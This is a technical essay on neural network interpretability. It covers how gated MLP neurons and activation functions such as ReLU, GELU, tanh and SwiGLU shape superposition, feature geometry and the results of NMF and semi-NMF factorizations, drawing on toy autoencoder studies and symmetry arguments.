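The gate and linear weights are nearly perpendicular in most neurons, but they can respond to the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to (1, 1). Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. One of their examples is a neuron that promotes "well" when both the gate and linear readings indicate it, as after "Oh". They argue that double checking makes detection more precise, because a positive activation requires both readings to be positive, which happens in a quarter of the plane instead of half. That requirement holds only for ReGLU, since under Swish two negative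 readings also give a positive, though weaker, activation.

### When the gate is closed

Gerstner and Schütze conclude that gated models are organized quite differently from older ones. They base this partly on earlier research that found depletion neurons mostly in the early layers of GPT-2, which uses GELU. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, report something similar for GELU models they trained themselves. In the largest, which has 405 million parameters, 83.2 per cent of neurons write against the direction that activates them, compared with half before training.

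But Oh and colleagues also measured OLMo-1B, which is gated and is one of the twelve models in the survey. In its strongest neurons, the output opposes the input in every block except the last. The disagreement may come from how the two studies define a neuron's input direction. Gerstner and Schütze use the weights. Oh and colleagues use the direction in which a small change to the input raises the activation most, which for a SwiGLU neuron, leaving out normalization, is

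Swish(u) · w_in + Swish′(u) · v · w_gate

where Swish′ is the slope of Swish. If the gate is usually closed, Swish(u) is slightly negative and w_in enters this sum with its sign reversed. A neuron that amplifies a direction when its gate is open then weakly suppresses the same direction when its gate is closed. The studies also looked at different neurons, since Oh and colleagues selected the sixteen strongest in each block and Gerstner and Schütze report the median.

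There is some evidence that the gate's sign matters in practice. In *GLUScope* (2026), Gerstner and Schütze report a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B-0424 between how similar a neuron's w_in is to its w_out and how often its gate is positive. Neurons whose weights look most like those of amplifiers therefore tend to have open gates less often. We can use a neuron's weights to classify what it would do with an open gate, but we need the signs of its gate to know how often the gate is open.

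### The neuron that promotes "again"

GLUScope is a tool for inspecting those signs. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B-0424 on about 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts. For each neuron, they recorded how often each sign combination occurred and which 16 texts gave the strongest values for that combination.

The worked example is neuron 31.9634, a depletion neuron in the model's last layer. Its w_out points towards "again", while w_gate and w_in both point away from it. More than two thirds of the neuron's activations are negative. This is unexpected because w_gate and w_in are similar, so one would expect u and v to usually have the same sign, which would make most activations positive.

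| Gate | Linear value | Effect on "again" | Frequency | Typical next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | promotes | part of the remaining 15.0% | no clear pattern |
| positive | negative | suppresses | 67.7% | "meanwhile", "instead", "later" |
| negative | positive | suppresses | part of the remaining 15.0% | no clear pattern |
| negative | negative | promotes | 17.34% | "again" |

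The last row shows the clearest pattern. When "again" is already a likely next word, as after "once", the stream points towards the "again" direction, so u and v are both negative. Their signs cancel, and the neuron adds a little more of that direction.

These activations never exceed 1.58, while the neuron's extremes are 3.48 and −5.12, both with a positive gate. Reaching 1.58 takes a linear value of at least 5.7 in size, because Swish of a negative gate is at most 0.28 in size. A list of the texts with the largest positive activations would show cases like "door" followed by "often", and a list of the most negative would show "meanwhile" and "instead". Neither list would include "again", although the frequencies in the table imply that more than half of this neuron's positive activations come through a negative gate.

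Looking at both extremes of activation is enough to understand some other neurons. Neuron 30.10972 of the same model promotes "when" through negative activations, which reach −6.14, while its positive ones reach only 2.67. Its main behavior would appear only in a list that includes negative activations. Neuron 31.9634 is harder to understand because its clearest behavior is at neither extreme.

Counting how often a neuron is active can go wrong in the same way. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) compares ways of sampling answers from a LLaMA model and treats a neuron as active when Swish(u) is above zero. By that rule, neuron 31.9634 is active in all the "meanwhile" cases and inactive in all the "again" cases.

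The neuron also shows that the sign is arbitrary. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze had stored w_in and w_out with the opposite signs, so they gave the neuron's extremes as +5.12 and −3.48, and the texts at the top of one list are at the bottom of the other.

This is a single neuron, chosen partly because it looked easy to interpret. Depletion neurons are rare in this model, so we can't infer from it how often closed gates matter elsewhere. The paper also didn't test whether removing the "again" activations changed the model's predictions.

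*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) provides better causal evidence. The study used models with smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, and selected a small set of neurons whose output distributions are far from normal. Setting only these neurons' negative pre-activations to zero made the models much worse at predicting text and at grammar tests. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the set left performance on grammar tests largely intact, even when the overall damage to prediction was similar. The shallow dip of the activation function can therefore carry information that a model needs, at least in a few neurons.

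### What one number per neuron loses

NMF cannot take gated activations directly because some are negative, and setting those to zero discards far more than it usually does for GELU neurons. If v is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the gate does, zeroing removes half of the total squared activation. Which half it removes depends on the arbitrary sign with which each neuron's weights are stored, so two equivalent copies of a network could give different features. Semi-NMF avoids this problem because reversing a neuron's sign reverses its entry in every feature direction but leaves the fit and the coefficients unchanged.

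Semi-NMF still receives only the product of the gate and the linear value. In the earlier example, u = −2 and v = −3 give an activation of 0.72, but so do u = 2 and v = 0.41, so this neuron's activation alone doesn't show which pair produced it. The activations of other neurons might, because semi-NMF factors thousands of neurons together, and contexts that suggest "again" probably differ from the rest at many of them.

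How much this loss matters depends on what the decomposition is for. The neuron adds 0.72 · w_out in both cases, so later layers receive the same contribution. The activation is therefore enough to explain the neuron's effect, but not why it activated.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used one signed activation per neuron to find the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the correct verb after phrases like "The parents", where "are" is right and "is" is wrong. They ranked the neurons by estimated influence, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoder features did no better for a given number of units, and the entries of the MLP layer's output, which are not a privileged basis, required about 100 times as many.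 This is good evidence that signed activations are useful units for tracing effects. They didn't test whether positive activations with open gates have different causes from those with closed gates.

Minimizing squared error creates a further difficulty for factorizations because it gives large activations most of the weight. When squared, the largest "again" activation is about a tenth the size of the neuron's most negative one. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) measured this imbalance across whole models. In a SwiGLU model with 30 million parameters, u was above 0.88 only 5.0 per cent of the time, but those cases contributed 54.9 per cent of the total squared activation. A factorization could therefore fit the layer well and still represent closed gates badly.

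Ge and colleagues also trained versions with a different gate, tanh(u)/cosh(u) times a constant. It peaks at u = 0.88 and falls to zero on both sides of the peak, and its negative half mirrors its positive half with the sign reversed. An input and its opposite therefore give the same activation, so a double negative is as strong as a double positive. The new gate changed the prediction loss by only about 0.1 per cent, lowering it in the model with 9 million parameters and raising it in the one with 30 million. In the larger model, however, the share of squared activation from u above 0.88 fell from 54.9 to 8.6 per cent. Two networks can therefore predict text about equally well even if their activation functions distribute activations very differently. Ge and colleagues did not factorize either kind of model, so they did not show whether the features also changed.

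### Splitting a neuron before factorizing it

Researchers could give a factorization more than one number per neuron. The table compares the options with the usual single activation.

| Data for each neuron | Suitable for NMF | Distinguishes open and closed gates | Tests in the works discussed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed activation | no | no | semi-NMF on Llama and Gemma, circuits in Llama |
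| Positive and negative parts | yes | no | none |
| Four parts, one per sign combination | yes | yes | inspection of single neurons in GLUScope, no factorization |
| Gate and linear values separately | no for linear values, nearly for Swish(u) | yes | decomposition of weights, not of activations |

Splitting by sign turns an activation of 5.28 into the pair (5.28, 0) and one of −5.28 into (0, 5.28). NMF can then run, and its result no longer depends on how the weights are stored, since reversing a neuron only swaps the two entries. Splitting into four gives each combination in the table its own entry. A layer of OLMo-7B would then have 44,032 rows instead of 11,008, and the "again" cases would get a row of their own.

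The disadvantage is that features no longer add. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron and another contributes −2. When both are present, the activation is 1 and the split data are (1, 0), whereas splitting each contribution separately and adding the results gives (3, 2). The problem arises wherever features partly cancel, so splitting would do least harm where few features share a neuron.

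Factorizing u and v separately has different problems. The linear values are weighted sums of the normalized stream, so non-negative directions are no better justified for them than for the stream itself. The gate values Swish(u) are almost non-negative and would suit NMF better. But the neuron multiplies the two, and a product of two sums contains every pairing of their terms. With 100 features for the gates and 100 for the linear values, the layer's output would be a sum of up to 10,000 products.

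Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, come closest to testing separate treatment, although they decompose weights instead of activations. Their method, ROTATE, takes one weight vector at a time and searches for nearby directions that strongly affect a few words and hardly affect the rest. After finding one, it masks those words and searches again, 50 times in all. They tested each direction by having a language model describe it and then write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. The direction passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

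In two layers each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, between 46 and 71 per cent of ROTATE's directions passed, compared with 33 to 49 per cent of directions from existing sparse autoencoders and 17 to 25 per cent for a random baseline. So the gate's weights can be split into parts that people can describe and that predict when the neuron responds. Avrahamy and colleagues ran this test only on w_gate, because the gate's activation is mostly positive and therefore simpler to analyze. They note that ROTATE in principle works equally well on w_in, which determines whether an open gate adds or subtracts w_out, but they didn't test it there.

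## Toy autoencoders in which only the activation function is changed

Nobody knows the true features of Llama or Gemma, so researchers can't check directly whether a factorization has found them. In a toy autoencoder, the researcher chooses the features, trains a small network to compress and rebuild them, and inspects the direction that represents each one. The researcher can also easily change only the activation function.

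### The model

Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard version in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The input x is a list of n feature strengths. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and rebuilds it:

h = Wx

x′ = f(Wᵀh + b) = f(WᵀWx + b)

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The activation function f was originally ReLU. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. In one setting, the network compresses 20 features into 5 dimensions, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before.

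The activation function f is applied to the readout, while the compressed layer h is linear, so h can have negative entries whatever f is. It also has no privileged basis, because rotating W leaves WᵀW, and therefore every output, unchanged. In both respects h resembles a residual stream that feeds into the next layer's neurons. Changing f doesn't change which values h can take, but it can change the feature directions learned in training.

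To see how, suppose that all features are equally important and that only feature i is active, with strength 1. The loss is

(1 − f(|W_i|² + b_i))² + the sum over all other features j of f(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

The first term of the loss is the error on the feature itself, and the second is interference, which makes absent features look present. With no activation function, every overlap between directions adds to the loss, and the network does no better than PCA. With ReLU, negative overlaps don't add to the loss as long as only one feature is active at a time.

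Elhage and colleagues trained a ReLU version with five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. At a sparsity of 80 per cent, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in the pentagon overlap positively, and a negative constant b removes part of this interference.

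### Two features in one dimension

The smallest opposite pair has n = 2, m = 1 and W = (1, −1), so h = x₁ − x₂. The readout is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

| x₁ | x₂ | h | ReLU(h) | ReLU(−h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. Shi and colleagues analyse the case where each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. In that case, the readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95 per cent when p is 0.05.

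The best linear readout of h explains exactly half of the variance in x₁, however rare the features are. If each feature has variance v, then h has variance 2v and its covariance with x₁ is v. The fraction of variance explained is the squared correlation, v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2.

The network could instead store one feature exactly and always output zero for the other. Its expected squared error would be p, compared with 2p² for the opposite pair, so the pair is better when p is below 1/2. If the readout outputs the dropped feature's average instead of zero, the error falls to p(1 − p), and the pair is better only when p is below 1/3.

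Elhage and colleagues also trained this network while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. The solutions jumped between ignoring a feature, giving it the whole dimension, and storing the two features as an opposite pair.

*Even Smaller Models of Superposition* lists sparsity, positive values and a nonlinearity such as ReLU as requirements for the trick. Without positivity, x₁ = −1 and x₂ = 1 both give h = −1, so no readout can tell them apart. If each feature is equally likely to be 1 or −1 when it is present, the best guess for x₁ at h = −1 is about −0.5. When features are rare, even an ideal readout then explains only about half the variance, no more than a linear one does.

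### How decompositions describe an opposite pair

A signed factorization of h reports this pair as one feature, while semi-NMF and one-sided dictionaries can return both.

Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to receive opposite directions, which makes such a pair even harder to distinguish from a single feature with two poles. For example, if "warm" and "cold" are separate features that never occur together, training may place them exactly where the ends of a temperature axis would be.

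The toy model gives some reason to prefer one-sided coefficients for a layer that feeds into ReLU neurons. But it isn't evidence that real features are non-negative, because Elhage and colleagues generated the data with non-negative features.

A one-sided dictionary can still miss half of a pair. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes two sparse autoencoders trained on a toy model. In one, a dictionary entry matched a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.9997 when the sign was ignored, but the entry pointed the opposite way and belonged to the feature's partner. It was never active for the feature it seemed to match, so removing it had no effect on that feature. Across the two autoencoders, five such pairs accounted for every feature that looked recovered but had no causal effect. Researchers should therefore keep the sign of the similarity when they compare a one-sided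 dictionary with known features.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests an encoder designed to represent each pair of opposite features with a single signed entry. When two or more features were active at once, fewer than 5 per cent of the pairs ended up in one entry, although some information about the signs remained.

### From ReLU to a linear readout

Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a slope a instead of setting them to zero. A slope of 0 gives ReLU and a slope of 1 gives no activation function, so we can vary the slope to calculate how much of the negative side a readout has to remove.

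Suppose two equally important features are so rare that they never occur together, and b is zero. If both directions have squared length s, a feature of strength 1 gives an output of s for itself and −as for its partner. The error is (1 − s)² + a²s², which is smallest at s = 1/(1 + a²). The table compares this minimum error with the error from storing just one of the features perfectly. The last column gives the threshold a²/(2 − a²), which is how important the second feature must be, relative to the first, before storing it reduces the loss.

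| Slope a | Best squared length | Error relative to storing one feature | Importance the second feature needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ReLU) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 1 (linear) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |

For equally important features, the opposite pair is better at every slope below 1, so a readout doesn't need to remove negative values completely. But as the slope rises toward 1, the benefit shrinks steadily, and the pair helps only when the features are similar in importance. At a slope of 1, every way of dividing the dimension between two equally important features gives the same error.

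### Six activation functions compared

Lad and Kostolansky (2023), in *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, replaced ReLU in this autoencoder with five other functions. They tried 10 features in 5 dimensions, 2 features in 1 dimension, and 200 equally important features in 20 dimensions. One of the functions, SoLU, multiplies each value by its softmax weight. These weights are positive, depend on all the values, and sum to 1.

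| Readout | 10 features in 5 dimensions | 2 features in 1 dimension |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | most important features first, then opposite pairs as sparsity rises | both stored at every importance once sparsity passes about 90 per cent |
| GELU, SiLU | many opposite pairs, with one feature dominating | often only one stored, even at high sparsity |
| Sigmoid | overlaps among all features at any sparsity above zero | similar to ReLU |
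| Tanh | most important features only, at every sparsity | nearly the same as a linear readout |
| SoLU | overlaps among all features at every sparsity | mostly both stored, with a preference for the more important one at low sparsity |

The comparison between tanh and sigmoid is the most informative, because tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid: tanh(z) = 2 · sigmoid(2z) − 1. Lad and Kostolansky suggest that tanh stores so few features because its outputs lie between −1 and 1, while the targets lie between 0 and 1.

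The algebra supports this explanation. If the targets for tanh ran from −1 for an absent feature to 1 for a fully present one, the tanh network would be exactly equivalent to the sigmoid network on the original targets, after rescaling W and b. In the original targets, 0 means "absent", and sigmoid's lower end flattens out at that value, while tanh's flattens out at −1. The difference depends on whether the function is flat near the output that an absent feature should have.

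With the original targets and no added constant, an opposite pair gains almost nothing from tanh. If a feature with value x produces the output t for itself, it produces −t for its partner, and the squared error (x − t)² + t² is at least x²/2. For two equally important rare features, the total squared error is therefore at least that of a linear readout. Tanh's curvature makes storing a single feature slightly worse, so the pair does about 1 per cent better than a single feature. This fits the trained networks, where Lad and Kostolansky saw a small difference from the linear case only when the two features were about equally important.

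GELU behaves more like ReLU when features are strong and more like a linear readout when they are weak. If the directions in a pair have squared length 1.14, a feature of strength 1 produces an output of about 1.0 for itself and −0.14 for its partner, which separates them well. A feature of strength 0.1 produces 0.06 and −0.05, little better than a linear readout. If the features ranged up to 10 instead of 1, GELU would separate most of them almost as cleanly as ReLU does. The difference between GELU and ReLU therefore comes partly from the scale of the artificial data. The same applies to SiLU. A real network can increase the scale by learning larger weights.

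SoLU suits this task badly. With ten outputs and the other nine pre-activations at zero, an output of 1 requires a pre-activation of about 2.1 and an output of 0.5 requires about 1.5, but a linear layer would halve the pre-activation when the feature's strength halves. If a second feature is also present at strength 1, each of the two needs a pre-activation of about 2.6. The softmax in this readout also makes the reconstructed features compete, rather than the entries of the compressed layer.

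### How the measurements depend on the activation function

Lad and Kostolansky say the GELU and SiLU networks map at most two features to a neuron. But their "neurons" are the entries of h, which has no privileged basis, so comparisons should use the overlaps in WᵀW instead.

For 200 features in 20 dimensions, they used a measure from Elhage and colleagues that divides the number of dimensions by the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. This gives dimensions per feature when every stored feature has a direction of length 1, which is roughly true with a ReLU readout. They report nearly 20 features per dimension for sigmoid and SoLU, but 200 features in 20 dimensions make at most 10 per dimension. The direction vectors with these two activations must be longer than 1, which makes the features look more crowded than they are.

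The measure can also miss overlap between features. Tanh and linear readouts both scored about one dimension per feature, which Lad and Kostolansky interpret as one feature filling each dimension. But when features are equally important, a linear network does equally well whichever 20-dimensional subspace it projects onto. The measure is exactly 1 for all these solutions, even if each of the 200 features gets a tenth of a dimension.

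A better measure for comparing functions is the capacity defined by Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*:

C_i = |W_i|⁴ / the sum over all features j of (W_i · W_j)²

The sum includes feature i itself, so C_i is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others. C_i is 1/2 for each feature in an opposite pair of equal lengths. Multiplying every direction by the same number does not change C_i.

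Scherlis and colleagues tested quadratic, ReLU and GELU functions in this autoencoder, with six features in three or five dimensions. They describe a large region of settings in which a feature's capacity stays close to 1/2, presumably because features form opposite pairs. Lad and Kostolansky, however, saw their average stay near 1/2 only with ReLU, and suggested that ReLU's sharp corner might be responsible. These findings can both be right, because the two groups measured different quantities. If the directions in a GELU pair have squared length 1.14, the average is 0.44, but each feature's capacity is still exactly 1/2.

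Scherlis and colleagues also used the same three functions in a second model, which computed a weighted sum of transformed features instead of reconstructing its inputs. In this model, the features that shared dimensions formed one large group spread over many neurons instead of separate pairs. The general pattern was the same for all three functions, so the task affected the geometry at least as clearly as the activation function did.

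### Informal reruns with 26 functions

Later informal reruns of the experiment with 26 more activation functions matched some of Lad and Kostolansky's results. Tanh produced little superposition, and GELU resembled a smoother ReLU with somewhat less superposition. One-sided functions generally produced more superposition than symmetric ones, as the leaky ReLU calculation predicts.

The results for SoLU and Sigmoid depend on the code used. With the original code from *Toy Models of Superposition*, SoLU had more superposition than ReLU at low sparsity but less as sparsity rose. With a different implementation, SoLU was among the functions with the most superposition. Sigmoid had a great deal of superposition in the first version but little beyond opposite pairs in the second. So the experiments don't establish whether SoLU increases or reduces superposition, even in this small model. They also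 omit the normalization step used with SoLU in language models.

In the reruns, most functions reached similar losses, between 0.0001 and 0.001 in the first version, despite very different arrangements of features. If this holds up, we can infer little from a network's performance about whether its features overlap. But losses become small at high sparsity whatever the network does. At a sparsity of 99.9 per cent, a network that always outputs zero has a mean squared error of only about 0.0003 per feature. A fair comparison would divide each loss by this baseline and repeat the training from enough random starting points to show how much the geometry varies by chance.

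### Data and loss also shape the directions

Real features are often correlated, and this can matter more than the readout. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) trained linear and ReLU autoencoders on the same 12 features, whose correlations followed a circle. The linear network always projected the features onto the leading principal components, which preserved the circle. The ReLU network learned much the same solution when it had fewer than 6 hidden dimensions. With 6 to 10, it arranged the features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12, it gave each feature its own dimension.

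When features are correlated, overlap between their directions can help with reconstruction. In an autoencoder trained on word co-occurrence in Wikipedia articles, "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas", and the months formed a circle even with a ReLU readout. Narrow layers and a penalty on large weights encouraged such solutions. When decomposing a layer that ReLU neurons read, it is therefore not safe to assume by default that features come in opposite pairs.

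The loss function matters as well. Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, removed the activation function and counted only the error on one chosen active feature. Their linear network fitted 100 features into two dimensions, and in one run the correct output was the largest for 31 of them. Commenters objected that this makes the task unrealistically easy, because the loss does not penalize absent features that appear active. Under the usual loss, the activation function has to suppress those false positives.

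An activation function that passes both positive and negative values can also suppress small overlaps between feature directions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, analyze the model with features of either sign and odd powers such as f(z) = z³. Cubing leaves 1 unchanged but reduces an overlap of 0.3 to 0.027. With d dimensions and at least d³ sufficiently rare features, superposition can reduce the error by an amount proportional to d³, compared with d for perpendicular directions. With 10 dimensions, the first reduction is 100 times the second, apart from constant factors.

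Cubing gives no advantage to opposite pairs, because the cube of −1 is still −1. It helps when many directions are nearly perpendicular, because it shrinks small values relative to large ones. Tanh does the opposite, shrinking large values proportionally more than small ones, so two symmetric functions can lead to very different representations. In the cubic model, each feature has negative as well as positive strengths, so a two-sided dictionary is the right choice.

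### ReLU in the compressed layer

The picture changes when the activation function acts on the compressed layer itself. Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU there and kept the one on the readout:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The entries of h are now real neurons, and h has a privileged basis. When features were common, a network with ten features and five neurons represented each of the five most important features in its own neuron. At intermediate sparsity, it stored three features in two neurons. Apart from scaling, the three features produced activations of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in those neurons.

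All three directions are non-negative, as the argument from solitary features requires, and the data satisfy NMF's sign constraint. But because the features are in superposition, NMF with two features would fit the data perfectly using only the first two directions and wrongly describe the third feature as the first two together.

This network doesn't need the ReLU in its compressed layer, because its task is only to copy the input. Elhage and colleagues found that if they also gave the neurons biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons above zero, where the ReLU is linear. Every activation vector then contains a constant background, so the argument based on features that are active alone no longer applies.

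They therefore gave the network a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each feature. The features now range from −1 to 1, and the input and output weights can differ:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

With three features and six neurons, the network used two neurons for each feature, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), which sum to |x|. NMF on these neurons would yield two features for each signed input, one for each sign. In the linear compressed layer, a signed factorization merges two separate features into one. The number of features a decomposition yields can therefore depend on whether the researcher takes the data from before or after the activation function.

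With 100 features and 40 neurons, every neuron represented a single feature both when features were always present and when each was present 30 per cent of the time. A few neurons became slightly polysemantic at 10 per cent, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1 per cent. Between those two levels, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features.

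## ReLU, tanh and a rotation-symmetric tanh in small networks

In the toy autoencoders, the activation function affects which features share dimensions. The activation function can also affect whether features line up with individual neurons. It determines how we can rewrite a layer's weights without changing what the network computes.

Suppose an invertible matrix M satisfies

σ(Mx) = Mσ(x) for every x

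We can then multiply the layer's input weights and constants by M, and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹. The activations change from a to Ma, but the network's output stays the same. If a factorization finds different features in these two versions of the network, its result depends on the arbitrary choice of M.

### Which matrices pass the test

With no activation function, σ(x) = x and every invertible matrix passes.

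A rotation-symmetric function changes a vector's length but not its direction. One example is

f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

where ‖x‖ is the length of x. Rotations and reflections pass because they don't change lengths. No other matrix does. The function multiplies x by tanh(‖x‖)/‖x‖, which falls as the length grows, so the two sides of the test agree only if Mx is always as long as x.

Tanh and ReLU act on each neuron separately, and both output 0 at 0. If the input has a single non-zero entry t, the test therefore requires σ(mt) = mσ(t) for every entry m of M. For tanh, as t grows, tanh(mt) approaches 1, 0 or −1 and m tanh(t) approaches m, so m must be 1, 0 or −1. For ReLU, setting t = 1 gives max(0, m) = m, so m cannot be negative, but any other value works.

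No row of M can have two non-zero entries. With tanh, a row (1, 1) and the input (t, t) would require tanh(2t) = 2 tanh(t), which is false unless t is zero. With ReLU, the same row and the input (1, −1) would require ReLU(0) = ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1), but the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. Similar inputs rule out every other pair of non-zero entries. Since M is invertible, it has exactly one non-zero entry in each row and column.

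| Activation function | Matrices that pass | Singles out the neuron axes | Gives each axis a fixed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | all invertible matrices | no | no |
| Rotation-symmetric tanh | rotations and reflections | no | no |
| Tanh | reorderings and sign flips of neurons | yes | no |
| ReLU | reorderings and positive scalings of neurons | yes | yes |
| GELU, SiLU | reorderings of neurons | yes | yes |

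*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) uses a broader test, σ(Ax) = Bσ(x), in which B may differ from A. For ReLU it gives the same answer. For x³ it allows any non-zero scaling, because doubling a pre-activation multiplies the activation by eight. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates the earlier paper's general theorem that, under a few technical conditions, any nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately allows only reorderings and rescalings, so all such functions single out the neuron axes.

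The symmetry test doesn't measure how strongly an activation function singles out particular directions. Leaky ReLU has the same symmetries as ReLU at every slope except 1, where it becomes linear, but in the toy autoencoder, the benefit of storing features in opposite pairs shrank steadily as the slope approached 1.

### What this implies for factorizations

NMF is compatible with ReLU's symmetries. Reordering neurons or multiplying them by positive numbers keeps the activations non-negative, and if a matrix M makes these changes and A ≈ ZY, then MA ≈ (MZ)Y with the same coefficients Y. But when the fit is not exact, multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 multiplies its squared errors by 100, so NMF may choose different features. Keeping only the largest entries of each direction, as Shafran and colleagues do with semi-NMF, also depends on scale. The gated models they studied have this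 problem too, because we can multiply a neuron's linear weights by any positive number and divide its output weights by the same number without changing the model's output.

For tanh, the sign of each neuron is arbitrary, as it is for gated neurons. Even if a tanh layer output only positive values, an equivalent network would output negative ones, so non-negative directions would have no special meaning. Semi-NMF again avoids this problem because it allows directions to have negative entries.

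With a rotation-symmetric activation function, the neuron axes are arbitrary. PCA and sparse autoencoders still give consistent results after a rotation, but NMF and methods that limit the number of neurons per feature do not. With no activation function, the lengths and angles in the layer are arbitrary too, so PCA's results also depend on which equivalent version of the network we analyze.

### Interpretability along rotated axes

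Godfrey and colleagues tested whether neurons are more interpretable than other directions in three image classifiers. The first was an ordinary ResNet-50, which applies a ReLU at the end of each block of layers. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without those ReLUs, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network with no activation function there. They counted how many of a layer's axes matched one of a fixed set of labelled concepts, then rotated the axes by increasing amounts and counted again.

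In the ordinary ResNet-50, the number of matches fell as the axes moved away from the neurons. In the ResNet-50 without the ReLUs it stayed about the same, and in the ConvNeXt it rose. This is what the symmetry test would suggest. However, both networks without the ReLUs had far fewer matches along any axes, so their counts had less room to fall. The experiment also compares ReLU only with no activation function, not with a different one.

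In another experiment, Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one small ReLU network to the later layers of another, trained from a different random start. When they could only reorder and rescale neurons at the join, accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points at all but one layer. An unrestricted linear map restored nearly all the accuracy. So the two networks' neurons represent some of the same things, but some of what the networks share lies along directions that aren't single neurons.

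### Moving the special axes

In an ordinary layer, the activation function acts along the neuron axes, so we can't tell which of the two the activations line up with. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated them by applying tanh along rotated axes:

σ(x) = tanh(x · b₁)b₁ + … + tanh(x · b_n)b_n

Here b₁ to b_n are perpendicular vectors of length 1. If they point along the neuron axes, this is ordinary tanh.

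In the main experiment, a small autoencoder compressed each image of a handwritten digit to 24 numbers and rebuilt the image from them. It had no activation function before the compressed layer, so tanh's limited range could affect the activations there only through training. For each pair of special directions, Bird rotated a cone through the plane containing them and measured the share of activation vectors within about 26 degrees of the cone's center.

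Before training, few vectors fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the share peaked when the cone pointed along the special directions, reaching around 90 per cent of the data in some planes but staying near zero in many others. In a network with 10 neurons, Bird repeated the measurement along the neuron axes and along random axes, and found almost no peaks. The activations had aligned with the axes of the activation function rather than those of the neurons.

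The activations didn't always line up with those axes, though. Bird also tried functions with one more special direction than there were neurons, spread evenly through the space. In the small autoencoders, activations gathered between the special directions, while in larger ones they gathered along those directions. So the function's special directions alone don't determine where the activations end up.

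### Removing the special axes

In *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, Bird (2025) then compared ordinary tanh with the rotation-symmetric version. The two functions agree along each neuron axis but differ elsewhere. The table gives their outputs for two inputs of equal length.

| Input | Ordinary tanh | Length of output | Rotation-symmetric tanh | Length of output |
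|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0.76, 0.76) | 1.08 | (0.63, 0.63) | 0.89 |
| (1.414, 0) | (0.89, 0) | 0.89 | (0.89, 0) | 0.89 |

Ordinary tanh shortens a vector along an axis more than one of the same length along a diagonal. The rotation-symmetric version shortens vectors of the same length equally, whatever their direction.

The autoencoders compressed small color photographs, each with 3,072 values, to between 12 and 32 numbers. They then applied up to three hidden blocks, each with an activation function and a linear map, followed by a last activation function and a linear map back to 3,072 values. Bird trained five networks with each activation function for 125 passes through the data. Apart from the activation function, everything, including the random starting weights and the optimizer that updates them, treated all directions in the layer alike as far as possible.

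For every pair of neuron axes, Bird selected the activation vectors that had at least 75 per cent of their length in the plane of those axes, then overlaid the planes in one plot. With ordinary tanh, training produced narrow, dense beams, usually along the axes or the diagonals between them. With rotation-symmetric tanh, the activations usually spread out smoothly, though some deeper networks formed clusters, mostly away from the axes. Images of handwritten digits gave similar results.

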